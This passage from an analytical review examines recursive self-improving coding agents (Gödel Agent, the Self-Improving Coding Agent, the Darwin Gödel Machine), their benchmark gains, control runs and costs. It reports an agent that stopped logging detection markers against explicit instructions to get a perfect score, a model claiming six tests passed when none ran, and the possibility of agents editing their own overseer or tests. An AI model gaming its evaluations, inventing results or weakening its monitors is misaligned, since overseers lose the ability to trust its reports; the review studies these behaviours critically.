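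| Sustained returns | Not tested | No comparison separates changes to the improver from changes to the policy |

Gödel Agent has the widest permission to rewrite itself, but its verdict on meta-level change falls short of "met" because the code printed for its four main benchmarks consists of task policies. The Self-Taught Optimizer could change far less, but every round produced a new improver, and its paper prints one in full. A record of how often Gödel Agent edited its improver, and what it changed, could raise the verdict.

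Persistence is also borderline, because changes made in memory disappear when the program stops. Yin and colleagues' released code saves the generated agent code to files, so at least the policies survive. Li and colleagues rate Gödel Agent only "partial" on continuation because it keeps no archive of earlier versions. An archive would help the agent recover from bad edits, but later rounds can build on earlier ones without it.

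Gödel Agent is more autonomous than the two earlier systems. The Self-Taught Optimizer kept the candidate with the best score, and Meta Agent Search stored every agent that ran. In Gödel Agent, the model decided whether to keep a change or undo it.

### Claims and limitations

The paper, which appeared at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2025, makes very strong claims but is also frank about its limitations. Yin and colleagues write in a figure caption that the agent can improve itself "without any limitation" and that it constantly enhances its own ability to optimize. In the limitations section, they raise the possibility that the agent becomes too complex to understand itself. It might then need "exponentially more intelligence" to continue, and could lose its original capacity for self-reference. They describe the point at which this happens as largely unexplored.

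"Without any limitation" could mean that the agent can change any part of its code. That is true except for the model, which the paper leaves for the agent to fine-tune in future work. If the phrase means that the agent can improve without limit, it conflicts with the Game of 24 runs that never overtook tree of thoughts.

The abstract's claim of "continuous self-improvement" has a similar problem. Most trials ended with a better policy, but performance fell at some point in 92 of 100, and no run went beyond 30 iterations. The experiments show that a program can rewrite its own improver and usually keep working, and that its task policy usually gets better in the process. The limitations section goes further, describing them as a demonstration that recursive self-improvement is feasible.

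On the project page, Yin and colleagues go further and refer to "continuous, compounding self-improvement". But the scores in the paper rise from a weak start, and most of the documented gains come from prompts, voting, code and stronger models. An improver that never changed could have produced all the documented gains.

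## April 2025: the Self-Improving Coding Agent

In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the same program performs tasks and improves the agent, so any edit to the task agent also changes the improver. Gödel Agent kept its task policy and its improver in separate functions, and most of its documented edits changed the policy. Robeyns and colleagues presented SICA at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They believed it was the first full coding agent to improve itself, since the Self-Taught Optimizer and Gödel Agent could not do ordinary software engineering work.

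### The loop

Each round has four steps:

1. The current agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and the system stores its results in an archive.
2. The system picks the best agent so far, which may be an older one.
3. That agent studies the archive, decides on an improvement and edits a copy of its own codebase.
4. The edited copy becomes the current agent, and the loop starts again.

If A_b is the best agent after t rounds, the next agent is

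Aₜ₊₁ = A_b(A_b, archive; θ).

A_b is both the program that does the editing and the code it edits. The Self-Taught Optimizer has the same structure, but it kept only its latest improver, while SICA can return to an earlier version after a bad edit. Zhang and colleagues later imitated SICA's selection rule in a control run called "DGM Greedy".

Robeyns and colleagues print the log of a typical round. One part of the agent compared earlier versions, looked at the tasks on which they had done best and worst, and recommended a new tool. Another part wrote the tool, tested it and fixed the faults it found. A third tried to test the tool by running the whole agent, but that failed after two minutes, so it tested the tool alone and reported success.

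In this log, the agent edits its code with a tool that applies diffs. Robeyns and colleagues do not describe giving the starting agent this tool, so an earlier round presumably produced it. This is good evidence that SICA's changes affected its improver, because the agent was using a tool it had made to write the next change.

### What counts as the best agent

The system ranks agents by a utility that combines the score s on a task (from 0 to 1), the cost c in dollars and the time t in seconds:

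U = 0.5 · s + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, t/300)).

Half of the utility comes from the score, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed. The system stops the agent after 300 seconds, and a timeout halves the utility for that task.

A correct solution that costs $2 and takes 150 seconds has a utility of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. A wrong one with the same cost and time scores 0.325, but an agent that gives up immediately, at no cost, scores 0.5. At that cost and time, attempting a task has a higher expected utility than giving up only if the chance of success is above 35%. The starting agent scored 17% on software repair, so an agent could have raised its utility by refusing the hard tasks. The published edits show no sign of this, perhaps because the improver is a language model that reads the archive and looks for useful features instead of searching blindly for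 higher utility.

The weight on cost and speed also affects which agent writes the next version. With equal weight for the four benchmarks and no timeout penalty, the formula gives about 0.59 for the starting agent and 0.57 for the agent from round 4, based on the published averages for each round. The later agent did much better on software repair, but it was slower and cost more. By this rough estimate, the system would not have chosen it.

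### The starting agent

The abstract describes an agent "equipped with basic coding tools". These tools let the agent open, close and overwrite files, run commands, do calculations and summarize the archive.

A main agent divided each problem among three sub-agents, for coding, general problem solving and reasoning. Each sub-agent worked with its own text and returned only a result, which kept the main agent's prompt short during long jobs. Most of the sub-agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the reasoning sub-agent used o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

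Another model, the overseer, ran alongside the others and read a record of their actions. If a sub-agent was repeating the same steps or had drifted from its task, the overseer could send it a message and, if that didn't help, cancel its work.

Robeyns and colleagues call this starting agent "sophisticated" in the body of the paper, but in a figure caption they refer to the "minimal code" needed for self-improvement to begin. In their description of the released code, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, they also call the agent minimal and write that it "can just about perform the meta-improvement task". The descriptions fit different parts of the program. People had already solved the problem of keeping the agent on track through a long job, but they had left it with an editing tool that almost any engineer would have replaced.

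The agent could also edit its sub-agents and its overseer. Robeyns and colleagues count the overseer among their safety measures, so a self-edit could in principle have weakened it. None of the first 14 edits appears to have changed the overseer.

### Fifteen rounds of coding

The main run lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000, or roughly $440 for each of its 16 agents. Every agent was tested on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the same 50 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems like those in programming contests. There were also two benchmarks made for the project. In one, the agent had to edit a file until it matched a target version, and in the other, it had to find where a program defines a given name.

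| Round | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Finding definitions | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17% | 65% | 82% | 35% | $1.91 | 130 s |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | 88% | 31% | $2.70 | 148 s |
| 8 | 27% | 64% | 93% | 33% | $2.03 | 129 s |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | 88% | 40% | $2.03 | 126 s |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | 86% | 40% | $1.66 | 113 s |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | 94% | 34% | $2.20 | 117 s |
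| 15 | 51% | 71% | 91% | 40% | $1.70 | 115 s |

The rise from 17% to 53% on SWE-bench Verified is too large to be sampling error. With 50 tasks per agent, the 95% margin for this 36-point difference is about 17 points. The margin is approximate because some of the scores are not whole numbers of tasks out of 50, so they cannot be simple counts of solved tasks. The 53% is the highest of 16 scores, so it somewhat overstates the gain. But the agents from round 9 onward averaged 45%, compared with 17.5% for the first four, so most of the gain remains when scores are averaged.

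Only two of the 15 single steps exceed their margins: the rise from 27% to 47% in round 9 and the rise from 27% to 53% in round 14. Both follow an unusually low score, which makes the next step look larger. The fall to 27% in round 13 did not necessarily set the search back, since the next agent could start from an older, better version.

The list of edits is another reason to distrust the score change from any single round. The largest early jump, from 22% to 38%, came in round 4, when, according to the appendix, the edit simplified some tests to make the code easier to maintain. It is hard to see how this could have helped the agent repair other people's software, and its LiveCodeBench score fell by 10 points in the same round.

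The gains in round 9 have a more believable explanation. The agent gave itself a tool that finds definitions by parsing the structure of Python code. Its score for finding definitions rose from 33% to 40%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks also come from Python projects, rose by 20 points. Robeyns and colleagues also credit the tool with gains on other tasks, though they did not test the same agent without it.

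The agent's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 65% to 71%, a difference of about three tasks out of 50. The margin of error on that difference is 18 points, so the result is compatible with no gain, and the score was below its starting value in most rounds. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* reports "additional performance gains" on this benchmark in its abstract but more cautiously calls the improvement subtle in the body.

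The agent's average cost fell by 11% over the run and its average time by 12%, but both varied by more than that from round to round. The agent with the best score on SWE-bench Verified cost more per task than the human-written one.

### The five-minute limit

Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit probably pushed the starting score below what one would expect from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five minutes is a short time to find and fix a bug in an unfamiliar project.

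An agent that can only overwrite whole files has even less time. If a file contains 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) and the model writes 80 tokens a second, each overwrite takes about two minutes, whereas replacing a few lines takes seconds. An agent that gets its first two overwrites wrong has no time for a third, even if it could by then produce the right correction.

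Robeyns and colleagues write that much of the initial improvement came from features that made file editing faster and the agent cheaper, and that SWE-bench scores usually reflect such features less. They do not say how much of the improvement this was, and it cannot be worked out from their table, because the first three edits all concerned file editing and the SWE-bench score stayed between 14% and 22% until round 4.

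Giving the first and last agents an hour for each task could show how much of the gain came from finishing within the time limit. If the gap shrank from 36 points to 10, most of the gain would have come from finishing in time. The last agent would still be much better for someone who needs answers within five minutes, but the rise from 17% to 53% would be weaker evidence of how far self-editing can improve a coding agent.

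The time limit also matters for recursion because it applied to the benchmark tasks, while a round of self-editing could take about an hour. An editing tool that saves two minutes may let the agent finish a task in time, but the agent could have managed without it when it had an hour to edit itself. Some of the benchmark gain may therefore not have made the agent better at improving itself.

### Mathematics and science questions

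Robeyns and colleagues ran a second search on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent added a geometry specialist, a symbolic calculator and several ways of checking answers, but the score barely changed.

The reasoning sub-agent's model, o3-mini, was already good at these questions. At high effort, it scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond on its own, while the whole agent averaged 76% over the two. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, calls this a critical negative result and compares the 76% with the 87%. But the 87% is for AIME only. The model's average on both is 83%, so the gap is about 7 points rather than 11. If the sub-agent used a lower effort setting, the scaffold may not account for all of that gap.

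In many of the logs, the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini and returned the answer, so a better scaffold could improve little. Robeyns and colleagues also suspect that some additions hurt performance. Models such as o3-mini are trained to reason through a problem at length, and a scaffold that prescribes a method may interrupt that reasoning. They didn't test this by removing the additions one at a time.

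The contrast between the two runs fits the view that a fixed model limits what rewriting can achieve. Repairing software takes many steps and depends on tools, so a poor scaffold wastes much of the model's ability and a better one can recover it. An examination question needs hardly any tools, so the scaffold matters less. Robeyns and colleagues similarly write, in their discussion of safety, that there seem to be limits to what changes to the scaffold alone can achieve.

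### Variations on a theme

The agent had trouble generating new ideas, which Robeyns and colleagues name as a key difficulty. Each bad idea used up a long editing session and a full run of the benchmarks. If the agent began with a poor suggestion, such as caching open files, its later suggestions tended to be variations on it. A failed version stayed in the archive as an example of what to avoid, but it could also lead the agent back to the same subject.

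The main run has the same pattern. Of the first 14 edits, ten concerned file editing or diff handling, three concerned finding definitions, and one added a tool for summarizing code. The agent added a "Smart Editor" in round 1. It later added a faster way to overwrite files, a diff-based version of the Smart Editor, and a component to tidy that editor's input, and made several changes to how the editor checked or displayed its edits.

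The choice of benchmarks probably contributed to this. Two of the four directly tested file editing and finding definitions, so an agent that studied its own results would keep finding reasons to work on those skills. It is hard to tell whether the agent lacked imagination or was responding sensibly to the tests. Another run might have gone quite differently, and the project's page lists reducing the variance between runs as planned work.

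### A better task agent, or a better improver?

SICA's design allows a gain in coding ability to improve the next round of self-editing. Robeyns and colleagues measured only the agent's performance on tasks, and they report no comparison of how well earlier and later versions edit an agent.

The scores alone show no acceleration. The best SWE-bench score so far rose by 21 points in the first five rounds, 9 in the next five and 6 in the last five. This could have happened because the agent never got better at improving itself, or because it did but the remaining tasks were harder.

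A fixed-improver control would have separated the two. The starting agent would make every edit, while the code it worked on continued to come from the best version so far:

Aₜ₊₁ = A₀(A_b, archive; θ).

Robeyns and colleagues report no such run. It would have cost roughly another $7,000, and a reliable comparison would have needed several runs of each kind. A cheaper test would have the first and last agents each edit the same codebase, say ten times.

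The paper also reports no repeat runs of either search. Because early ideas have so much influence, the results could easily depend more on which edits the agent happened to try than on random variation in scoring.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, outside researchers Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent, with GPT-5 making the edits and GPT-5 mini doing the tasks. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 40% to 50%, a gain of six tasks that is within the margin of error. After 360 of the planned 800 task evaluations, the run repeatedly failed because the agent's requests had become too long for the model. On Polyglot, with different models, the score rose from 20.3% to 25.4%.

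These gains are much smaller than the original 36 points, but Wang and colleagues changed the models, the starting agent and the number of evaluations, so the rerun does not contradict the first result. It does suggest that the size of the original gain depended a good deal on where the agent started, as it did in Gödel Agent's runs on the Game of 24.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent on the five conditions

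| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-level change | Met | The task agent and the improver were one program, and its edited versions wrote later changes |
| Persistence | Met | Each round started from the best version so far |
| Generality | Not tested | Every reported score comes from tasks that guided a search |
| Autonomy | Partly met | The agent chose and wrote its edits, while people set the utility, the selection rule and the main benchmarks |
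| Sustained returns | Not tested | One rising score, with no fixed-improver control and no comparison from the same start |

Although the system ran on six benchmarks, the paper does not show that its improvements generalize. The run on AIME and GPQA was a new search, and Robeyns and colleagues did not test the agent from the coding run on those questions. Nor did they test it on any of the other 450 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or with another model. A tool for parsing Python would probably help with other Python projects and not with Rust programs, but the paper has no data on either.

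On autonomy, Robeyns and colleagues note that the agent itself created the project's two custom benchmarks when they prompted it to. They present this as evidence that such a system could one day write its own tests. The released code keeps the benchmark definitions in the same directory as the rest of the agent's code, so an agent that edits its whole codebase might be able to edit the tests used to judge it, although none of the first 14 edits changed them.

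According to the abstract, a coding agent can edit itself "and thereby improve its performance on benchmark tasks". That fairly describes the results on the 50 software repair tasks. The introduction makes a stronger claim, that self-referential programming of this kind is "a sound alternative" to designing agents by hand. To support that, the final agent would have to perform about as well as one that engineers had built with the same model, the same time limit and $7,000 worth of labor.

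## May 2025: how the Darwin Gödel Machine works and what it scored

Zhang and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Japanese company Sakana AI, published the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) a month after the Self-Improving Coding Agent and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. Any working agent in the DGM's archive, even a weak one, can write the next edit, whereas the earlier system always built on its best version so far.

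### One iteration

The search starts from one human-written agent. On SWE-bench, this agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one that runs commands and one that views, creates or overwrites whole files. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent simple so that improvements would be easy to see.

In each iteration, the system uses a formula to draw a parent from the archive. It then sends a second language model, OpenAI's o1, the log of a task that the parent failed. o1 writes a problem report, like the ones in SWE-bench, proposing one improvement to the agent. The parent receives the report as an ordinary coding task and edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

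One of these reports was a request for a command that replaces an exact piece of text in a file and does nothing if the text is missing or occurs more than once. The parent added the command, removed the one that overwrote whole files, and wrote five tests. The resulting child, agent 24, solved 40.5% of its benchmark tasks.

The system tests each child in stages. The child first attempts 10 SWE-bench tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two then attempts another 140, for a total of 200. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so giving all 80 children the full 200 would have cost more than $90,000. Polyglot testing has only two stages, and a child must solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to attempt the other 50.

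Finally, the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the 80 children (about 41) met this standard, and the system discarded the rest.

### Choosing a parent

The selection formula favours agents that score well and have few children. If agent i has a score αᵢ between 0 and 1, and nᵢ children that can still edit code, its weight is

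wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + nᵢ).

An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight, wᵢ, divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor in wᵢ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and passes through 0.5 at a score of 50%. The second factor halves the weight after the agent has one working child and cuts it to a third of its original value after two.

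Suppose that agent A scores 50% and has nine working children, while agent B scores 30% and has none. Their weights are

- A: 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.050
- B: 0.119 × 1 = 0.119

The weaker agent, B, is therefore 2.4 times as likely as A to become the parent. If neither had children, A would be 4.2 times as likely as B. A's weight drops below B's when A has its fourth working child.

The paper describes an agent's chance of selection as "roughly proportional" to its score, but the sigmoid is much steeper than that at low scores. If two agents have the same number of children, one that scores 40% gets 5.7 times the weight of one that scores 20%. An agent that scores 0% can still be selected, as Zhang and colleagues intended, but its chance is only about 1/75 that of a 50% agent.

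The formula counts only working children, so an agent that keeps producing broken copies stays as likely to be chosen as before. It also leaves out the children's scores, although these would be more direct evidence of an agent's skill at self-modification than its own benchmark score.

### Who does what

| Part of the loop | What carries it out | Could the search change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the parent | A fixed formula | No |
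| Proposing the change | o1, with a human-written prompt | No |
| Writing the change | The parent agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, except for the model |
| Testing the child | A benchmark that people chose | No |
| Admitting the child to the archive | A fixed rule | No |

The paper's main text describes the second row differently, saying that each parent "analyzes its own benchmark evaluation logs" and proposes the next feature, but an appendix explains that o1 does this. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because they found it reasoned better than the other available models. They see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do the diagnosis itself.

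If p is the parent, ℓ the log of a failed task and D the diagnosis by o1, the child is

c = p(p, D(p, ℓ); θ).

The parent changes over the run, but D stays the same. Deciding what to change is an important part of the improver's work, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent made that decision itself, so the DGM is less autonomous in this respect. *Hyperagents*, which has the same lead author as the DGM paper, calls the diagnostic step handcrafted and says it limits the DGM's capacity for self-improvement.

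The researchers put a good deal of engineering advice in the prompt for o1. The prompt includes a summary of the agent's files and a request for one improvement that would help with any software project. The researchers also advised against forcing the agent to use a particular tool, because it is good at choosing its own tools, and against loops that might never end. For Polyglot, they added warnings about specific mistakes in tool definitions, such as putting a field at the wrong level, presumably because they had seen agents make them.

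The prompt also includes the private tests that decide whether the failed task counts as solved. The coding agent doesn't see these tests during evaluation, but o1 could in principle reveal their contents in its proposal, and the agent could then store the answers in its own code. Zhang and colleagues respond that they inspected the logs and code changes by hand and saw no sign of memorized solutions. They released the models' output logs, so outsiders can check this. They add that many of the improvements also helped with other tasks and models.

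Their answer is convincing on memorized solutions, but an agent can also fit its test tasks in subtler ways that an inspection for memorized answers would not catch. The best SWE-bench agent checks whether its edits touch any files besides tests. It recognizes a test file only if the path starts with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". This works for Django and Sphinx, the two projects behind the first 60 tasks, because both keep their tests in a top-level folder. Astropy, another project in the benchmark, keeps its tests in folders inside its packages, so the check would mistake them for source code.

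### An agent that defeated its own test

When the text so far was very long, Claude sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 iterations to fix this problem, giving each agent a score from 0 to 2 on three SWE-bench tasks. The search found a way around this scoring method.

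To detect imaginary tool calls, the researchers had the scaffold add markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own text, where the scoring code could find them. One agent scored 1.67 after changes that included removing imaginary calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, because it had stopped logging the markers, against explicit instructions, and the scoring code could no longer detect any imaginary calls it still made.

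The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* also describes the invented test logs as reward hacking. In the main runs, though, private tests determined the score, so an invented log could mislead the agent but couldn't raise its score.

### The scores after 80 iterations

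| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The 30-point gain on SWE-bench is far too large to be sampling error. The margin of error on the difference is about 9 points if both agents attempted all 200 tasks, and about 12 if the starting agent attempted only 60.

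The full Polyglot benchmark gives a better estimate of the improvement than the 50 tasks that guided the search, because it consists mostly of tasks the search didn't use. The gain was 16.5 points on the full benchmark and 24 on those 50 tasks. Choosing the best of many agents by their scores on 50 tasks would produce this kind of gap. But most of the improvement carries over to the other 175 tasks. If the best agent solved the same 19 of the 50 tasks in the full test as it did during the search, it also solved about 50 of the other 175, or 29%. By the same calculation, the starting agent solved 14% of them.

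Zhang and colleagues report no such test on the full SWE-bench Verified. Their 200 tasks come from only three of its 12 projects, and 153 are from Django, a framework for building websites. They based their choice of 50 tasks on a smaller version of the benchmark that its developer intended to be representative, but half of its tasks are from Django and half from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. The 50.0% therefore mostly measures how well the agent repairs Django.

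The researchers ran the Polyglot search three times, with a mean score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They report no repeats of the SWE-bench search, so it is unclear how much its result depends on a few lucky proposals.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code changes in both runs. It also attempted the SWE-bench tasks, but o3-mini attempted the Polyglot ones. A scaffold change that helps o3-mini with programming exercises doesn't necessarily help Claude rewrite an agent, so the rising Polyglot score is weaker evidence of better self-modification than the rising SWE-bench score.

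### What the search changed

Six edits led from the starting agent to the best SWE-bench agent:

1. The agent checks that its solution changes source code and not only tests. If the check fails, it starts again, with up to three attempts in total.
2. It can view a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file.
3. It edits files by replacing an exact piece of text.
4. It summarizes the earlier conversation when the text becomes too long for the model.
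5. It uses its attempts to produce up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model help choose the best.
6. It sees its earlier solutions and their test results before trying again, and asks the model to choose only if the best solutions have tied test scores.

The best Polyglot agent has similar features. It makes up to three attempts and receives the test output from earlier ones. It can also edit part of a file, undo an edit, and extract individual test results in several programming languages.

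These are sensible changes, but the starting agent made some of them easy to find. The description of its editing tool included the line "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported", which names the gaps that the second and third edits filled. The fifth edit relies on a function for ranking solutions that people had apparently already written, since the first edit leaves the line that imports it unchanged. The starting agent had no use for this function because it made only one attempt at each task. The search still had to discover that making several attempts and ranking them would help.

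How a change is implemented can matter as much as the idea behind it. Agent 6, like agent 24, gained a tool for editing parts of files, but it scored 23.3% while agent 24 scored 40.5%. (The appendix seems to have swapped the proposals that led to these two agents.) Agent 6's tool had three modes, and the default still overwrote the whole file. To make a smaller edit, the model had to supply a list of actions, and the tool rejected the result if the beginning or end of the file had changed too much. Agent 24's tool needed only the old text and its replacement.

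Zhang and colleagues use this pair to show that different versions of the same feature can lead to very different scores. But the comparison isn't clean, because agent 24's parent could already view ranges of lines, while agent 6's tool was built directly on the original. The scores also correspond to 14 of 60 tasks and 81 of 200, so the two agents probably faced different task sets.

Two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A search that always built on its top scorer might have abandoned both. The researchers present these cases as showing the benefit of keeping weaker agents in the archive.

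Some of these dips may have been due to chance. When two agents each score about 20% on 60 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so a small drop doesn't show that an edit made the agent worse. The archive helps here too, because it keeps good agents that scored low by chance.

### Comparison with agents that people designed

For SWE-bench, the main comparison is with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In April 2025, it had the highest score of any open-source entry that the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. With the same model as the DGM, it solved 53.0% of all 500 tasks and 102 (51.0%) of the 200 that the DGM used. The DGM's best agent solved 100 of those 200, so the two are effectively tied. Zhang and colleagues fairly call their agent comparable and acknowledge that it falls short of the best closed-source systems.

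A much simpler human design did about as well as the DGM. Anthropic, which developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reported 49% on all 500 tasks with a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Its engineers had tried several editing methods and found that replacing an exact piece of text was the most reliable. Their tool makes the replacement only if the old text occurs exactly once. The DGM's third edit follows the same rule and uses the same parameter names, "old_str" and "new_str".

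The DGM's starting agent had the same model and the same two kinds of tools as Anthropic's agent, but scored 20%, which was 29 points lower. Differences in prompts, working limits and task sets may explain part of this gap, but the starting agent's whole-file editing tool was an obvious handicap. Much of the DGM's gain therefore came from catching up with a plain, existing scaffold. The DGM's final agent also makes up to three attempts at each task, while Anthropic's makes one and works until it decides it has finished.

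OpenHands also shared part of its design with Anthropic's agent. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) examined both agents' logs and concluded that OpenHands had kept Anthropic's prompt and added a system message, which gives the model standing instructions. The best open results that people had achieved with this model therefore relied heavily on one simple approach.

The DGM's best agent scored far higher on Polyglot than the human-designed agent Aider, but the comparison didn't follow the benchmark's standard rules. Zhang and colleagues removed the second try that agents normally get after seeing the test results, because they consider a single submission closer to real programming. The DGM's search optimized its agents for this stricter test, while Aider's developers had worked under the standard rules.

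Sakana AI writes that such systems could soon outperform hand-designed ones. The Polyglot result gives this some support, subject to the caveat about the rules, but on SWE-bench the search only matched hand-designed systems.

### What the run cost

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly three times as much as the main run of the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Testing probably accounted for most of the cost. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost $350, so testing 41 working agents comes to about $14,000, not counting any of the longer tests. On Polyglot, 60 tasks cost about $5 per agent with o3-mini.

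The better agents also tended to cost more to use than the starting agent, although some expensive ones did worse than cheaper ones. A user who adopts the best agent therefore pays more for every task, on top of the cost of the search.

Zhang and colleagues point out that companies with leading coding agents pay full-time engineers to develop them, and that computing is getting cheaper. They say they achieved their result "without human intervention". That is true of the 80 iterations, but people had prepared the starting code, the benchmark and the advice to o1.

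Spending $22,000 on the search was a poor investment in 2025 for someone who only wanted a coding agent, because OpenHands was free and did just as well. The researchers see more promise in using the method to produce specialized agents for many kinds of work, since people would otherwise have to design each agent by hand. The search could be worth its price where no good hand-designed agent exists, if the work can be scored as cheaply and reliably as a programming exercise.

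## What the Darwin Gödel Machine's control runs show

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%, but this gain alone doesn't show that its agents became better at improving themselves. To test for that, Zhang and colleagues ran a control that kept the improver fixed, which none of the papers on the other four systems includes. The team also ran two versions of the search that restricted which agents could become parents.

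### Four versions of the search

In the full system, the parent p carries out o1's proposal D(p, ℓ) on its own code. In the control, the starting agent g₀ writes every edit:

c = g₀(p, D(p, ℓ); θ).

The archive, the formula for choosing parents and the rule for admitting children stay the same. The code that g₀ works on can improve during the run, but g₀ still has its whole-file editing tool in the last iteration.

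The other two versions keep self-modification. With greedy selection, the system always builds on the best-scoring agent, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does. Without an archive, it always builds on the latest agent that can still edit code, even if that agent is worse than its predecessor.

| Run | Who writes the change | Possible parents | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Share of the full system's rise |
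|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent | Any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% | 100% |
| Fixed improver | The starting agent | Any agent in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% | 63% and 58% |
| Greedy selection | The parent | The best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | 66% and 67% |
| No archive | The parent | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 10% and 0% |

With a fixed improver, scores rose 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Roughly three fifths of the full system's gain therefore required no recursion. The remaining 11 and 10 points are the best available estimate of what self-modification added.

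Sakana AI writes that the control "performs far worse", which is strong wording for a run that achieved most of the gain. Li and colleagues argue that the control would be competitive if a fixed improver explained the full result, and they conclude that the control is not competitive. That rules out the fixed improver as the whole explanation, but it still accounts for most of the gain.

Self-modification with greedy selection, which keeps no archive, beat the control by only 0.7 points on SWE-bench and one task out of 50 on Polyglot. The gain was small because one bad edit left a worse agent to make all later edits. Removing the archive lowered scores by 27 and 24 points, more than twice as much as keeping the improver fixed did.

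A useful fifth run would have combined a fixed improver with greedy selection. A score of about 39% on SWE-bench would have meant that self-modification added nothing under greedy selection, while about 29% would have meant that it added as much as it did in the full system. Without that run, it is unclear whether self-modification helps only when the search can also return to weaker agents.

### How firm is the gap?

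The control's 39.0% on SWE-bench corresponds to 78 of 200 tasks, compared with 100 of 200 for the full system. If the two scores were independent, the margin of error on the 11-point difference would be about 10 points. The real margin is probably somewhat smaller, because both agents attempted the same tasks. (The greedy run's 39.7% is not a whole number of tasks out of either 60 or 200, so its margin is harder to estimate.)

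This margin doesn't cover differences between searches. Zhang and colleagues report a single SWE-bench run of each version, and a second run might find a good editing tool earlier, later or not at all. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) gives an idea of how much such searches vary. They ran three methods of scaffold search twelve times each, with two models and two coding benchmarks, and scored the resulting agents on held-out tasks. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 1.9 to 4.7 points. Some of this was scoring noise, since the scores of the unmodified starting scaffold also varied by 2.2 to 2.8 points.

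If scores from SWE-bench searches had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and chance would be very unlikely to produce an 11-point gap. If the scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the gap would be only 1.7 times the standard deviation of the difference, which is suggestive but not decisive. These figures are only a rough guide, because Darzi and colleagues used a simpler scaffold and simpler tasks than the DGM did.

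On Polyglot, the single-run comparison is weak. The scores of 38% and 28% represent 19 and 14 tasks out of 50, and the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. But the full system averaged 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Because scores on 50 tasks come in steps of two points, only 38%, 42% and 42% fit these figures. The paper's main comparison therefore seems to use the lowest-scoring of the three runs.

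The control scored 12.7 points below the mean of the three full runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and allowing for that puts the margin for run-to-run variation at about 11 points. The gap just exceeds this margin, assuming that control runs vary no more than full ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeats of the control that would test this assumption.

All these control scores come from tasks that guided the search. If the control's gain shrank on the whole Polyglot benchmark by the same proportion as the full system's did, the 10-point gap would narrow to about 7 points. The paper has no score for the control's best agent on the whole benchmark, although the test would have cost only about $20.

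A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the fixed-improver and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each. Much of the extra money probably went on testing, because the full system produced more working agents and more that qualified for the longer tests. Each point gained cost about $730 in the full run and $530 in the fixed-improver run. The full run's 11 extra points cost another $12,000, or about $1,100 each.

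For $22,000, the control could have run for about 176 iterations instead of 80. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is preferable to one that stagnates, even if it costs more. They say the control's gains tapered off quickly. If so, more iterations would have added little. Running the control twice and keeping the better result would not have closed the gap either. With standard deviations like those in Darzi and colleagues' experiments, it would add one to three points on average. The difference in cost makes the comparison less fair, but it probably doesn't explain the result.

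Together, the two benchmarks make it more likely than not that self-modification helped, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. A more reliable estimate for SWE-bench would need at least three runs of each version, costing about $96,000 in total.

### More children that work

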